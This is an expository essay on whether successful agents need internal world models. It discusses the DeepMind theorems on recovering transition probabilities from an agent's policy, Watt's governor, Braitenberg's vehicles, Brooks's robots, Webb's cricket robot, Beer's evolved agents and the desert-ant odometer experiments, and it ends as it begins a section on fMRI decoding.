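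### How choices between goals reveal a world model

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, considered agents that can pursue many goals in the same environment, unlike a cruise control, which has one task. They described such an agent by its policy, the rule that turns its history and current goal into an action. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of all these probabilities with a limit on its error.

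The simplest goals are to be in some state now, at the next step or eventually. An agent can also have a sequence of such goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a series of repairs in order or to find an engineer and alert her. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth up to *n*, if the best possible agent would achieve it with probability *q*, this agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)*q*.

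Theorem 1 is that anyone who knows the policy of such an agent can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when *n* = 51 and about 0.053 when *n* = 201. Even if δ is 0.9, which allows the agent to succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent would, the error at *n* = 201 is at most about 0.16.

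To see how the proof works, suppose we want to find out how likely a door is to open when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most *k* times in 25 pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open more than *k* times. (Each push counts as two sub-goals and the button as one, so the depth is 51.) We then look only at which button the robot would press for each value of *k*.

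If the door opens half the time, the chance of at most 11 openings is 34.5%, so a robot with δ = 0.1 has to press blue when *k* is 11. When *k* is 12, the two options are equally likely to succeed, so it may press either. When *k* is 13, the chance of at most 13 openings is 65.5%, so it has to press red. The robot switches from blue to red at 12 or 13. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, an error of 0.02, which is well within the guaranteed 0.105. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at a small family of goals like these.

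The model may omit rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at *n* = 201 and δ = 0.1 is slightly more than 0.01, so the agent could treat that transition as impossible. The model may also omit some causal facts. Suppose air pressure and the needle of a barometer always change in the same step. An agent that predicts both together can achieve all its goals without knowing which one moves the other. It would need to know this only if someone changed the environment, for instance by gluing the needle in place. In an earlier paper, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that agents that adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model.

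Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and then queried their policies with either-or goals. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The method still worked even though agents at every level of training failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

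However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each had learned an explicit estimate of the transition probabilities and planned with it. The method had no access to that estimate, so the experiment shows that one can recover an agent's model from its choices alone. But Richens and colleagues also concluded that there is "no model-free path to general agents", and testing this would require agents trained without an explicit model.

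As Richens and colleagues say, their theorem also leaves open whether the agent uses its world model to plan, since it shows only that the policy encodes one. The paper appears in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*, but "contain", in the other title, is closer to what they proved than "need".

The recovered model is reliable only where the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent does not meet the required standard on some set of goals, one can construct a model that differs from the real environment but makes the agent's choices on those goals look competent. For example, a robot that wrongly expects a door to stick will choose as a competent robot would if the door did stick. Someone who knows only the robot's choices cannot tell whether the door sticks or the robot is wrong.

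### Agents with one-step goals

The bound in Theorem 1 is useless at *n* = 1 because it divides by zero. Richens and colleagues therefore examined myopic agents separately. These are agents whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. They proved in Theorem 2 that an optimal myopic agent's policy places no limit on any single transition probability.

Suppose a left lever opens a door with probability 0.9 and a right lever with probability 0.6. An agent that wants the door open at the next step should pull the left lever, but it should do the same if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, so its choice shows only that the left lever is at least as good as the right. The proof uses the extreme case, an environment where all actions have the same effects. Any choice is optimal there, whether the door opens always, never or half the time.

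This case is consistent with the minimal condition. If one lever is better, an agent that reliably picks it has usable information about the levers, even though it lacks a world model, and it would do worse if someone swapped its preferences. The agent can do without information about the actions only when they are all equally good.

### Policies that choose at random

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, but many artificial agents choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to these agents, provided that δ is less than a half. A robot that chose its button by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, so if δ were a half or more, its choices might reveal nothing. The guarantee for random policies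 is weaker. For a probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 with 25 pushes and 0.08 with 100.

Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough, at least for agents that don't choose at random. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes. Given the choice, an optimal agent will prefer three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one opening (0.3), but one opening to four failures in a row (0.240). From these two choices alone, an observer can deduce that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

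A further assumption of Theorem 1 is that the agent does reasonably well at *every* goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced this with a limit on its average shortfall, and also allowed random choices. He treated each either-or goal as a bet. If the two options would succeed with probabilities *u* and *v*, and the agent picks the worse one with probability *w*, its shortfall relative to the best choice is

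*w* × |*u* − *v*| / max(*u*, *v*).

When the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, an agent with a shortfall of at most 10% can pick the worse option only about 11% of the time. When they are 0.51 and 0.49, it can pick the worse option every time and fall only 4% short. To do well on average, the agent must therefore get the clear-cut bets mostly right, and its choices on those bets are enough to estimate each probability.

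Richens and colleagues' bound on the error shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper, but Nayebi's includes a term at least as large as the average shortfall, at any depth. This term is to be expected, because an agent with an average shortfall of 10% might be competent almost everywhere and know nothing about a few parts of its environment. Nayebi concludes more generally that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

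### Hidden states and memory

Real agents rarely see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes proved that his result for random policies still holds when they don't, even for a robot to which all states look the same. This is possible because the goals in the proof concern what the door really does, not what the robot can observe. The robot only has to press the right button. It can then move about at random and, because there is no time limit, it will sooner or later have pushed the closed door 25 times, without ever needing to find out whether it succeeded.

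Cifuentes notes that if the goals were about the agent's observations instead, the blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. He also thinks the result might fail if agents were penalised for taking a long time. Nayebi makes the related point that different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observable behaviour, so one generally cannot tell from an agent's success which mechanism is at work. He instead derived limits on how far an agent's memory can confuse histories that make different observations likely.

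*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) is also about what must be in memory. Its theorem applies to the rat that turns left at a junction because of where the food was last time. Suppose two mazes look identical at the junction, but the food is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The rat could tell them apart earlier, perhaps from a smell at the entrance. If it does nearly as well as possible in both mazes, its memory when it reaches the junction must usually differ between them.

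The theorem specifies by how much. For each maze, let ε be how far the rat falls short of the best possible result, *g* the value it loses by turning the wrong way, ρ the probability that it reaches the junction, and γ^*t* the discount on rewards that arrive after *t* steps. Let η = ε/(ργ^*t* *g*). The distance between the two distributions of memory states is then at least

1 − η₁ − η₂,

where 0 means that they are the same and 1 that they never overlap. If the rat always reaches the junction, its shortfall in each maze is a tenth of the value of the food, and we ignore discounting, the distance is at least 0.8. Someone who could read the rat's memory at the junction, and had no other clue, could then tell which maze it was in at least 90% of the time.

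This result is much closer to Dennett's condition than a theorem about recovering transition probabilities is, because it concerns information that the animal has to carry and use. It depends on the junction being the same state in both mazes. A rat that smelled food on the left and then walked along the left-hand wall would reach the junction in a different position, and could keep following the wall. In such cases, as with the ticks on the shoe boxes, the information still affects the choice, but through the body or the surroundings.

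Yamin and colleagues also proved that one can reconstruct the local transition probabilities from a memory with enough information to predict the values of certain one-step goals. This is less surprising, because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Those values are averages over the possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

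Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers every good regulator, including the many simple machines that do their jobs with no apparent model. They therefore redefined what it means to have a model. Under their definition, an agent has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment, updated in response to sensor input.

Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree a minute when it is on, and the room cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The heater switches off when the room reaches 21°C and on when it reaches 19°C. From a normal start, only four combinations ever occur: on at 19°C or 20°C, and off at 20°C or 21°C. Virgo and colleagues call such a set of combinations a regulating set if the system never leaves it and all its members are acceptable. If *R* is the regulating set, the belief we attribute to the agent in state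 *x* is

ψ(*x*) = { *y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R* },

that is, every state of the environment that can occur together with *x*. So we can say that the heater believes the room is at 19°C or 20°C when it is on, and at 20°C or 21°C when it is off.

These beliefs update correctly. If the heater is on and the room is at 19°C or 20°C, the room must be at 20°C or 21°C a minute later. If the sensor registers 21°C, the heater switches off, and the new belief, "20°C or 21°C", is true. If it doesn't, the room must be at 20°C, and the heater keeps the belief "19°C or 20°C", which is vaguer than it could be but still true. More generally, Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent keeps a system within acceptable limits if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and according to which it is succeeding.

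The theorem is so general that it applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so we can attribute only one belief to it, roughly that everything is as it should be, and that belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and whose success depends on those changes.

Virgo and colleagues also say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set to use. They describe their work as part of an attempt to formalise Dennett's intentional stance. Like Dennett, they hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, even though the observer chooses the interpretation.

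This theorem therefore can't show that successful regulators meet the minimal condition, because the doorstop is successful and has no usable information about the door. Even a belief that changes with the agent's state may not involve usable information. Suppose we add a dial to the heater that follows the room's temperature but controls nothing. We can then attribute more exact beliefs to the heater based on the dial's position, even though the heater doesn't use that information.

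### A giant lookup table

If we can recover information about an environment from an agent's choices, the agent is in some sense using that information, since different information would have meant different choices. But the information need not be in any particular internal state. The philosopher Ned Block described a test case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in a limited time. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins as the present one has, and produces that conversation's next line. The machine could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

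A policy that assigns an action to every history and goal is formally a table of the same sort. Theorem 1 still applies to a robot that literally stores such a table and looks up every action in it, because the theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside. We can work out from the robot's choice of buttons that the door opens about half the time.

Yet no single entry contains this fact. The test with 25 pushes has one entry for each value of *k*, and these entries change from "blue" to "red" around the middle. Changing one entry changes only one choice. To make the robot act as though the door opened 70% of the time, we would have to rewrite every entry whose best action depended on the door. In an agent that plans with an explicit model, changing one number would change all these choices.

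The table contains usable information about the door, because the robot would do worse if we scrambled the entries, so it meets the informational part of the minimal condition. But if a representation is something we can alter on its own, as we can alter a chess program's entry for the position of a knight, then nothing in the table represents how likely the door is to open. Theorem 1 does not distinguish this robot from one that does represent that likelihood.

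The robot still needs a memory to keep its place in the table. Yamin and colleagues' theorem implies that this place must differ between two mazes that call for different turns at the same junction. But the place also differs between histories that vary only in some irrelevant detail. Nothing in the robot groups together the histories that matter in the same way, as a single memory of "food on the left" would.

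Richens and colleagues write that a competent agent "must have learned" a model, but their proof applies to the finished policy, however it came about. Someone could in principle fill in the table at random and happen to get every entry right. We could then recover accurate probabilities from the table, but by Dretske's definition it would carry no more information about the environment than Swampman's apparent memories do. This hardly matters in practice, because it is so unlikely.

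The size of the table matters more. The LessWrong post *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* says that we can imagine an infinite table that perfectly imitates an agent, but that practical limits such as memory rule it out. In Richens and colleagues' small test environment, each action has at most five possible outcomes, so a complete model has at most 500 nonzero probabilities. A table with a separate row for every history would need up to about 95 trillion rows for each goal to cover ten steps from one starting state. An agent with room for a few thousand numbers cannot store all those choices separately. If it chooses well in most of these cases, many of its choices must depend on the same stored information, though that information need not take the form of the 500 probabilities.

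## Machines that act well without an inner model

The theorems showing that agents need a world model apply to agents with many goals, and they imply little about a machine with one narrow job. Philosophers and roboticists have offered several such machines as evidence that a system can act sensibly without representing its surroundings. Any of these machines would count against Dennett's condition if it also had no usable information about anything other than itself. The best-known examples all use such information, but they lack something more specific that cognitive scientists had often assumed was necessary, such as a map, a plan or a separate step of recognition.

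### Watt's governor

A steam engine that drives a row of looms should turn at a steady speed, but the load on it changes whenever someone starts or stops a loom. James Watt solved this with a device that millers already used in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms hanging from it, each with a metal ball on the end. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so the valve closes as the arms rise, which slows the engine, and opens as they fall.

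In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted this with how a programmer might do the job. A computer could measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to turn the valve, turn it, and start again. It would have to store a figure for the speed and pass it from one step to the next. The governor has no such steps. Its arms simply obey

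d²θ/d*t*² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*,

where θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω the engine's speed, *n* the gearing between engine and spindle, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the arms and *r* the friction at the hinges. The first term swings the arms out, the second pulls them down, and the third damps their movement. Van Gelder held that nothing in the governor represents the engine's speed, and that it might be a better model for cognition than the computer is.

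Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed. Van Gelder had pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answered that they rely on the idea of representation without using the word. The valve cannot respond directly to the speed of a wheel, so Watt inserted a part that registers the speed in a form the linkage can use. Both agreed that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make the angle a representation. Bechtel thought it was one because the valve also uses the angle.

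Van Gelder also denied that there is a proper correlation, because the arms take time to move and their angle lags behind the speed. Bechtel replied that a representation that lags is simply a little wrong, as representations can be. The equation allows a more exact answer. When the arms are steady, the terms for their movement vanish, leaving

cos θ = *g* / (*l*(*n*ω)²).

If the arms are half a metre long, they settle at about 60° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and at about 44° when it turns 50 times. Below about 42 turns a minute they hang straight down, so the angle is the same at all those speeds. While the arms are rising or falling, the angle alone does not determine the speed, but the angle and the way it is changing together do, since one can solve the first equation for ω. The arms' movement therefore carries information about the speed throughout, but the valve responds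 only to the angle, so the information it uses is slightly out of date.

Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, so that representation was "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool" for describing their relationship. Bechtel saw no reason why one thing cannot stand in for another that it also influences. This seems right, since a speedometer represents a car's speed even though the driver changes that speed in response to the reading.

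If someone clamped the governor's arms at one angle, the engine would slow down under a heavy load and race under a light one. So the governor uses information about the speed. Ramsey might still call the arms a relay, like the firing pin of a gun. But they do more than the thermostat's strip, because the valve responds to their whole range of positions. Scrambling the match between angle and speed would stop the governor from regulating the engine.

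Watt's governor has no model of the load. When more looms are running, the valve has to stay further open, which requires the arms to stay lower. If they settle at 55° instead of 60°, the spindle turns about 56 times a minute instead of 60. A cruise control with an integrator would remove this small, steady error, but the governor never does.

Van Gelder's position was also milder than his remarks about the governor suggest. In an introduction he wrote with Robert Port the same year, he allowed that the states of a dynamical system can represent things, provided that the rules for how it changes apply to numerical quantities and not to representations as such. Bechtel concluded that the real disagreement is often about the format of representations, particularly whether they resemble sentences. In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blogger who had long admired van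 Gelder's argument admitted that Bechtel might have changed her mind about part of it.

Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, argues that opponents of representation have relied too much on intuitions about simple systems like Watt's governor. He suggests that a better comparison is the MONIAC, a 1949 machine in which water flowed between tanks to show how money moves through an economy. Differential equations describe the water just as well as they describe the governor's arms, yet the water levels obviously stand for sums of money, at least to the economists who use them.

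### Braitenberg's vehicles

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg imagined machines as simple as the governor but able to move around. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one for each wheel. Each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, and the more light it receives, the faster that motor runs. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns left. It heads toward the lamp, speeding up until they collide.

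If each sensor instead drives the motor on its own side, the vehicle turns away from the lamp. In a third version, each sensor slows the motor on its own side when it detects light, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp and comes to rest in front of it. Braitenberg described the three vehicles as aggressive, cowardly and loving. He expected people who saw only the behaviour to guess at something more complicated than a pair of wires. He thought it was easier to invent a machine that does something than to work out from its behaviour how it does it.

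This is a good warning against inferring a rich inner life from behaviour, but it does not show that the vehicles lack information. The difference between the two sensors' signals carries information about the direction of the lamp, and the wheels respond to that difference. If someone swapped the wires, the light-seeker would steer away from the lamp. The vehicle keeps no record of the lamp, so once someone switches the lamp off, nothing in the vehicle carries information about where it was.

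### Brooks's layered robots

Robots of the 1970s typically used their sensors to build a detailed model of the room, then planned with it before moving. They were slow, and if someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan could fail. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that such models get in the way. He divided a robot's control system into layers, each of which connected sensing to action and produced useful behaviour by itself.

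His first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors, which measure distance by echo. Its lowest layer avoided obstacles by treating each echo as a push away from whatever had caused it. The push weakened with the square of the distance, so an object one metre away pushed four times as hard as one at two metres. The robot added up the pushes and moved in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly in front. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone walked up to it, and then scurry away without hitting anything.

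The second layer made the robot wander. About every ten seconds it chose a random heading and added it to the pushes from the obstacles. The third layer looked for a distant open space and steered the robot towards it. The lower layers might push the robot off course to get round a chair, so the third layer tracked how far the wheels had turned and corrected the heading. Each layer could override the output of those below it, but the lower layers kept running, so the robot still avoided obstacles while it explored.

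Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in the same laboratory, wandered into people's offices and took empty drinks cans from their desks. Its parts exchanged few messages. The arm started to reach when the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something interrupted a beam of infrared light between its fingers. So if someone put a can in the hand, the arm would withdraw as if the robot had found the can itself. The robot could sense whether its hand was full, so it did not need to store that information.

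Brooks summed up this approach in the slogan that the world is its own best model. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that can look again has less reason to store what it saw. This argument is persuasive for obstacles and cans, but it doesn't help with anything the robot's sensors can't reach.

Allen has usable information about its surroundings, since every echo changes where it goes. Its third layer also stores some, as a heading and a record of the robot's movement. Brooks would probably have agreed. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later complaint that critics took him to be advocating "absolutely no representation". He said he had rejected only the representation schemes of traditional artificial intelligence, which describe the world as a set of individual objects that the system identifies and tracks over time.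 Dennett's condition does not require a scheme of that kind.

### A robot that finds a singing cricket

A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards his song. She has to recognise the song of her own species and work out where it is coming from. Barbara Webb built a series of robots to test whether the cricket's brain needs to do these things in that order. The first was made of Lego, according to the project's page, *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots*. Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, describe later versions that could respond to recordings of real crickets.

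A cricket's ears are on its legs, and a tube connects them, so each eardrum receives sound from both sides. The robot imitates this with two microphones 18 mm apart, a quarter of a wavelength at the song's usual pitch of about 4.7 kHz. Sound from directly to the left therefore reaches the right microphone a quarter of a cycle, or about 53 microseconds, after it reaches the left one. A circuit delays each microphone's signal by another quarter of a cycle and subtracts it from the other microphone's signal. The signal subtracted from the left microphone's is half a cycle late, so the subtraction doubles the left output, while the two signals on the right coincide and cancel out. This turns a small difference in timing into a large difference in loudness, but only for sounds of roughly the right pitch.

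Four simulated neurons control the robot's turns. Each ear excites an auditory neuron, which excites a motor neuron on the same side and weakens the connection between the two neurons on the other side. An auditory neuron fires sooner when the sound is louder, so the motor neuron on the side nearer the singer fires first and the robot turns that way. Each connection to a motor neuron also weakens quickly with use and needs a gap in the sound to recover. If the bursts of sound come too fast, the connection can't recover between them, and if they come too slowly, the effect of each burst fades before the next arrives. The motor neurons therefore fire only in response to songs with a suitable rhythm.

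Webb and Harrison played songs to the robot in which the bursts of sound started between 18 and 82 milliseconds apart. The robot tracked songs with intervals between 26 and 58 milliseconds, and did best between 34 and 50, much as crickets do. When they played the same song from two speakers, the robot went to one of them instead of wavering between them, and more often to the louder one.

The robot reproduced behaviour that researchers had taken as evidence of a separate recogniser in the cricket, although no part of the robot compared the songs on its two sides. A song from directly overhead gives no direction, but crickets still start turning as if they were following something. The robot did too, because its two sides were never perfectly equal. If a continuous tone then sounds from one side, crickets turn away from it, towards the side where the song's rhythm is clearer. The robot also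 turned directly away from the tone.

A larger version of the robot had to find a speaker in an ordinary room, and did so in 20 of 22 trials. The two failures seemed to be due to echoes. Webb and Harrison then added a visual reflex, copied from insects, that keeps the robot on a straight course by opposing any rotation of the scene. At first this also opposed the robot's own turns towards the song. In one classic solution, the animal predicts how the scene will move when it turns and cancels that part of the signal, which takes a kind of inner model. Webb and Harrison instead switched the reflex off during turns. When they made the left motor run 20% too fast, the robot reached the speaker in only about half of ten trials without the reflex. With the reflex, its paths were about as good as they had been with matched motors.

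The robot uses information about the direction of the song, since swapping the microphones would send it the wrong way. It also uses information about the rhythm, since a song with the wrong rhythm does not make it turn. But it does not first put this information into a state that means "cricket" and then decide where to go.

### An agent that catches circles

The cricket robot responds to one kind of signal and ignores others. Sorting objects into two categories and treating them differently looks more like cognition. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses a simulated agent that does this. Circles and diamonds fall from above, one at a time, and the agent has to move left or right to end up under the circles and away from the diamonds. Its seven sensors each measure distance along a ray. They feed five fully interconnected interneurons,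 which drive two motor neurons.

The state *s* of each neuron changes according to

τᵢ d*s*ᵢ/d*t* = −*s*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ σ(*g*ⱼ(*s*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)) + *I*ᵢ,

where the *w*s are the strengths of the connections, *b* and *g* set how easily and how sharply a neuron responds, σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1, and *I* is the input from a sensor. The constant τ determines how slowly the neuron changes, and so how long it keeps a trace of earlier input. Beer did not choose these values. He started with random ones and used a simulated process of evolution, which kept and varied the agents that performed best. In seven of 14 runs the result scored over 90%. The best agent averaged 97% on 10,000 random trials.

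This agent first centres itself under the object and then scans back and forth beneath it. It has only seven rays, so a circle and a diamond look very similar from a distance, and moving probably exaggerates the difference. The agent relies mainly on width. The circles were 30 units across and the diamonds about 42, and when Beer tried objects of intermediate widths, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at about 33.

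Beer tested when the agent decides by replacing a circle with a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. The agent was committed to catching the object at some moments and open to change at later ones, so it seemed to make and unmake its decision several times. He also held objects still at various distances. Fairly close up, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond. Closer still, it did the opposite, although it would never have been in that position in a normal trial.

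Beer found no circle or corner detector among the interneurons, and no evidence that any combination of them stands for the object's width. The same neurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. He therefore held that their activity matters because of how it shapes the agent's movement and its sensitivity to later sensory input. Changing a neuron can cause a particular mistake, but he thought this proves only that the neuron has a role in the dynamics.

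His analysis makes a good case that no state of the agent means "circle", but it does not show that the agent lacks information about shape. The sensors connect to the motors only through the five interneurons, so if the agent treats a circle and a diamond differently from the same starting point, information about the difference must have passed through those cells. The agent's position also carries some of this information. Once the agent has moved differently under a diamond, the object appears at a different angle, which affects what happens next even if the interneurons keep little trace of the earlier view. Someone who examined only the network at a single instant could easily miss the information.

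### What a working machine proves

A machine that does a task without some feature shows that the feature is not necessary for that task, in that environment and to that standard. Webb's robot follows a cricket's song without a separate recogniser, which is a substantial result because biologists had treated this behaviour as evidence for one. In *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, Brancazio and Meyer (2023) similarly argue that models such as Beer's agents, and even materials that move by themselves, are valuable because they do things that people had expected to involve internal representation. We can then no longer infer the representation from the behaviour alone.

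A machine that acts well without an inner model does not prove that an animal lacks one. Webb and Harrison noted that a cricket has around 100,000 times as many neurons as their circuit, controls six jointed legs and does much else besides find mates. They claimed only that the evidence so far did not require a more complicated explanation than theirs. Beer compared his agent to a frictionless plane in physics, which clarifies a principle but does not accurately model any real surface.

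One also has to check that the machine lacks the feature in question. This is easy for a map or a plan, since a designer knows whether she has put one in. It is much harder for usable information, because a builder can put it in without thinking of it as information, as Watt did when he made the angle of the governor's arms depend on the engine's speed. To show that a machine succeeds without usable information, one would have to scramble the relation between its states and its surroundings and find that it still succeeds. The governor, the vehicles and the robots would all stop succeeding. A doorstop would still work, but few people would call its behaviour intelligent.

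### Objects that are not there

In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected that sceptics about representation had picked easy cases, in which the thing the machine responds to, such as a lamp or a singing cricket, keeps acting on its sensors. Clark's "representation-hungry" problems instead involve absent things or abstract similarities. Someone planning next summer's holiday, for example, receives no signals from it. Clark and Toribio argued that a system that copes with such problems must have inner states that stand in for what it cannot sense.

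*Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark's commentary on Beer's paper, praised the analysis as a "tour de force". Beer accepted part of the objection, since his falling objects are always in view. But he pointed out that a system needs only internal state, of any kind, to go beyond its present input. An agent with internal state can respond to the same scene differently depending on its past, carry out a sequence of actions without prompting, and prepare for what is coming. Nearly every physical system has internal state, and few people would say they all represent something.

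That is a fair point about the word "representation", but the minimal condition still holds. For an agent's behaviour to suit an absent object, and not merely differ from one occasion to the next, something that influences the agent now must depend on what the object was like, as it does for the rat at the junction. This trace of the object is usable information, whether or not anyone calls it a representation.

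However, the trace need not be in the nervous system. Beer and Paul Williams studied agents that see two objects fall, one after the other, and must catch the second if it is smaller than the first. The first object is gone by the time the second appears. Beer summarised this work in *Information and Dynamics in Brain Body Environment Systems*, a talk announced by the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. He says that "both largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies" evolved.

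An agent could use its body to remember an object's size by moving right after a large object and left after a small one. If the two sizes are equally common and the agent always moves to the correct side, its position then carries one bit about the first object, and its neurons can return to the same state in either case. When the second object falls, the angle at which it appears depends on where the agent is, and the agent responds accordingly. An experimenter could test this by sliding the agent to the other side before the second object falls. If the agent then behaved as if the first object had been the other size, it was using its position as a memory, much as the person searching the shoe boxes used her ticks.

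This is the most serious difficulty such machines raise for Dennett's wording. He required the nervous system itself to contain the information, but here it does so only once the second object comes into view, and even then only as a difference in what the sensors register. One can save the condition by counting the agent's body and position as part of the system, or by requiring only that the nervous system have the information when the agent acts. Either change is reasonable, but accepting either means accepting that some of what a brain needs can be kept outside it.

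An agent can store little information in its position, and it cannot rely on this method if it has to move for some other reason. When Maja Mataric, in Brooks's laboratory, wanted a robot called Toto to return to places it could not sense, she gave it something like a map. Toto followed walls, and whenever it met a new landmark, such as a corridor running north, it assigned a small module to the landmark and linked that module to the one for the previous landmark. Activating the module for a destination sent Toto there. The activation spread along the links, and at each landmark Toto took the direction from which the activation had come by the shortest route. The map consisted of active parts of the control system, with no separate program to read it, but the links between modules matched the routes between places, and Toto used them to find its way.

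None of these machines groups things by abstract similarity, which is harder than grouping them by a simple physical property. The many differently shaped objects that Beer's agent treats alike have the same width, and crickets' songs share a rhythm. Someone listing everything in a house worth insuring, by contrast, has to group together a violin, a ring and a signed letter, which reflect light in quite different ways.

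## Experiments on animals and brains

Desert ants of the species *Cataglyphis fortis* walk straight home after a winding search for food. If an experimenter picks up an ant at the food and puts it down somewhere else, it still walks about the right distance in the direction that would have taken it home. So the information that guides the ant must travel with it. An agent that remembers something by standing in a particular place, by contrast, loses that memory when moved.

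### The ant's odometer

To walk home, the ant needs to know the direction and distance of the nest. It gets the direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. In 2006 three biologists published a test of a much older idea, that the ant measures the distance by its steps.

Researchers trained ants in Tunisia to walk 10 metres along a narrow channel from the nest to a feeder. They then caught ants at the feeder and lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on stilts made of pig bristles, and shortened others' by removing the lower part of each leg. Each ant set off home with a piece of food in a second channel, parallel to the first. An ant turns round and paces back and forth where it expects to find the nest, so its pacing shows how far it thinks it has to walk.

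Ants with normal legs searched about 10.2 metres from the release point, ants on stilts at 15.3 metres and ants on stumps at 5.75 metres, with 25 ants in each group. The biologists then put the altered ants back in the nest. The next time these ants reached the feeder, they had walked there on their altered legs, and on the way home those on stilts searched at 10.55 metres and those on stumps at 10.25 metres. The operation had therefore not damaged their ability to judge distance, and they misjudged it only when their stride changed between the outward and return trips.

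A normal stride was 13 mm long, so the outward journey took about 770 strides. Ants on stumps averaged 8.6 mm per stride, so the same number of strides would cover 6.6 metres, fairly close to the distance they walked. Ants on stilts averaged 14.8 mm, which gives only 11.4 metres, far short of the 15.3 metres they walked. The biologists got a better match by assuming that ants on stilts ran at 0.48 metres a second, although those ants had averaged 0.29. In a later analysis, the same team compared strides at equal stepping rates and reported that the predicted and actual distances agreed. Even so, the 2006 results for stilts are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

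Other explanations of how ants judge distance fit the evidence less well. An ant that timed its journey at the normal speed of 0.31 metres a second would walk home for about 32 seconds. On stilts, it would cover about 9.4 metres in that time, not the observed 15.3. Ants judge distance just as well when they carry a load, so they do not seem to measure effort. They can also judge distance in complete darkness, so they do not need to see the ground moving past.

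The ant on stumps therefore acts on wrong information about where the nest is, though what exactly is wrong is debatable. If the ant's state at the feeder meant "770 strides to go", it became false when the legs got shorter, because the nest was now about 1,160 strides away. If it meant "10 metres to go", it was still true, and the ant made its mistake while measuring its walk home. On either reading, when the ant stops and starts to search, it is in a state appropriate to having reached the nest, but the nest is still more than four metres away. The ant's muscles are working properly and its senses are intact, so the error is in the state that tracks how far it has walked.

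The experiment does not show where in the ant this state is or what form it takes, and the biologists thought the ants most probably do not literally count. They showed that the ant uses the information, but they did not observe the state that carries it. Neuroscientists who record from brains usually have the opposite problem, because they can observe a state that carries information but have not shown that the animal uses it.

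### Decoding brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. These changes follow the activity of nearby neurons. To decode a scan, researchers train a classifier on patterns recorded while someone looked at, say, shoes and chairs. If the classifier can then use new scans to identify which of the two the person was looking at, the patterns carry information about the category.

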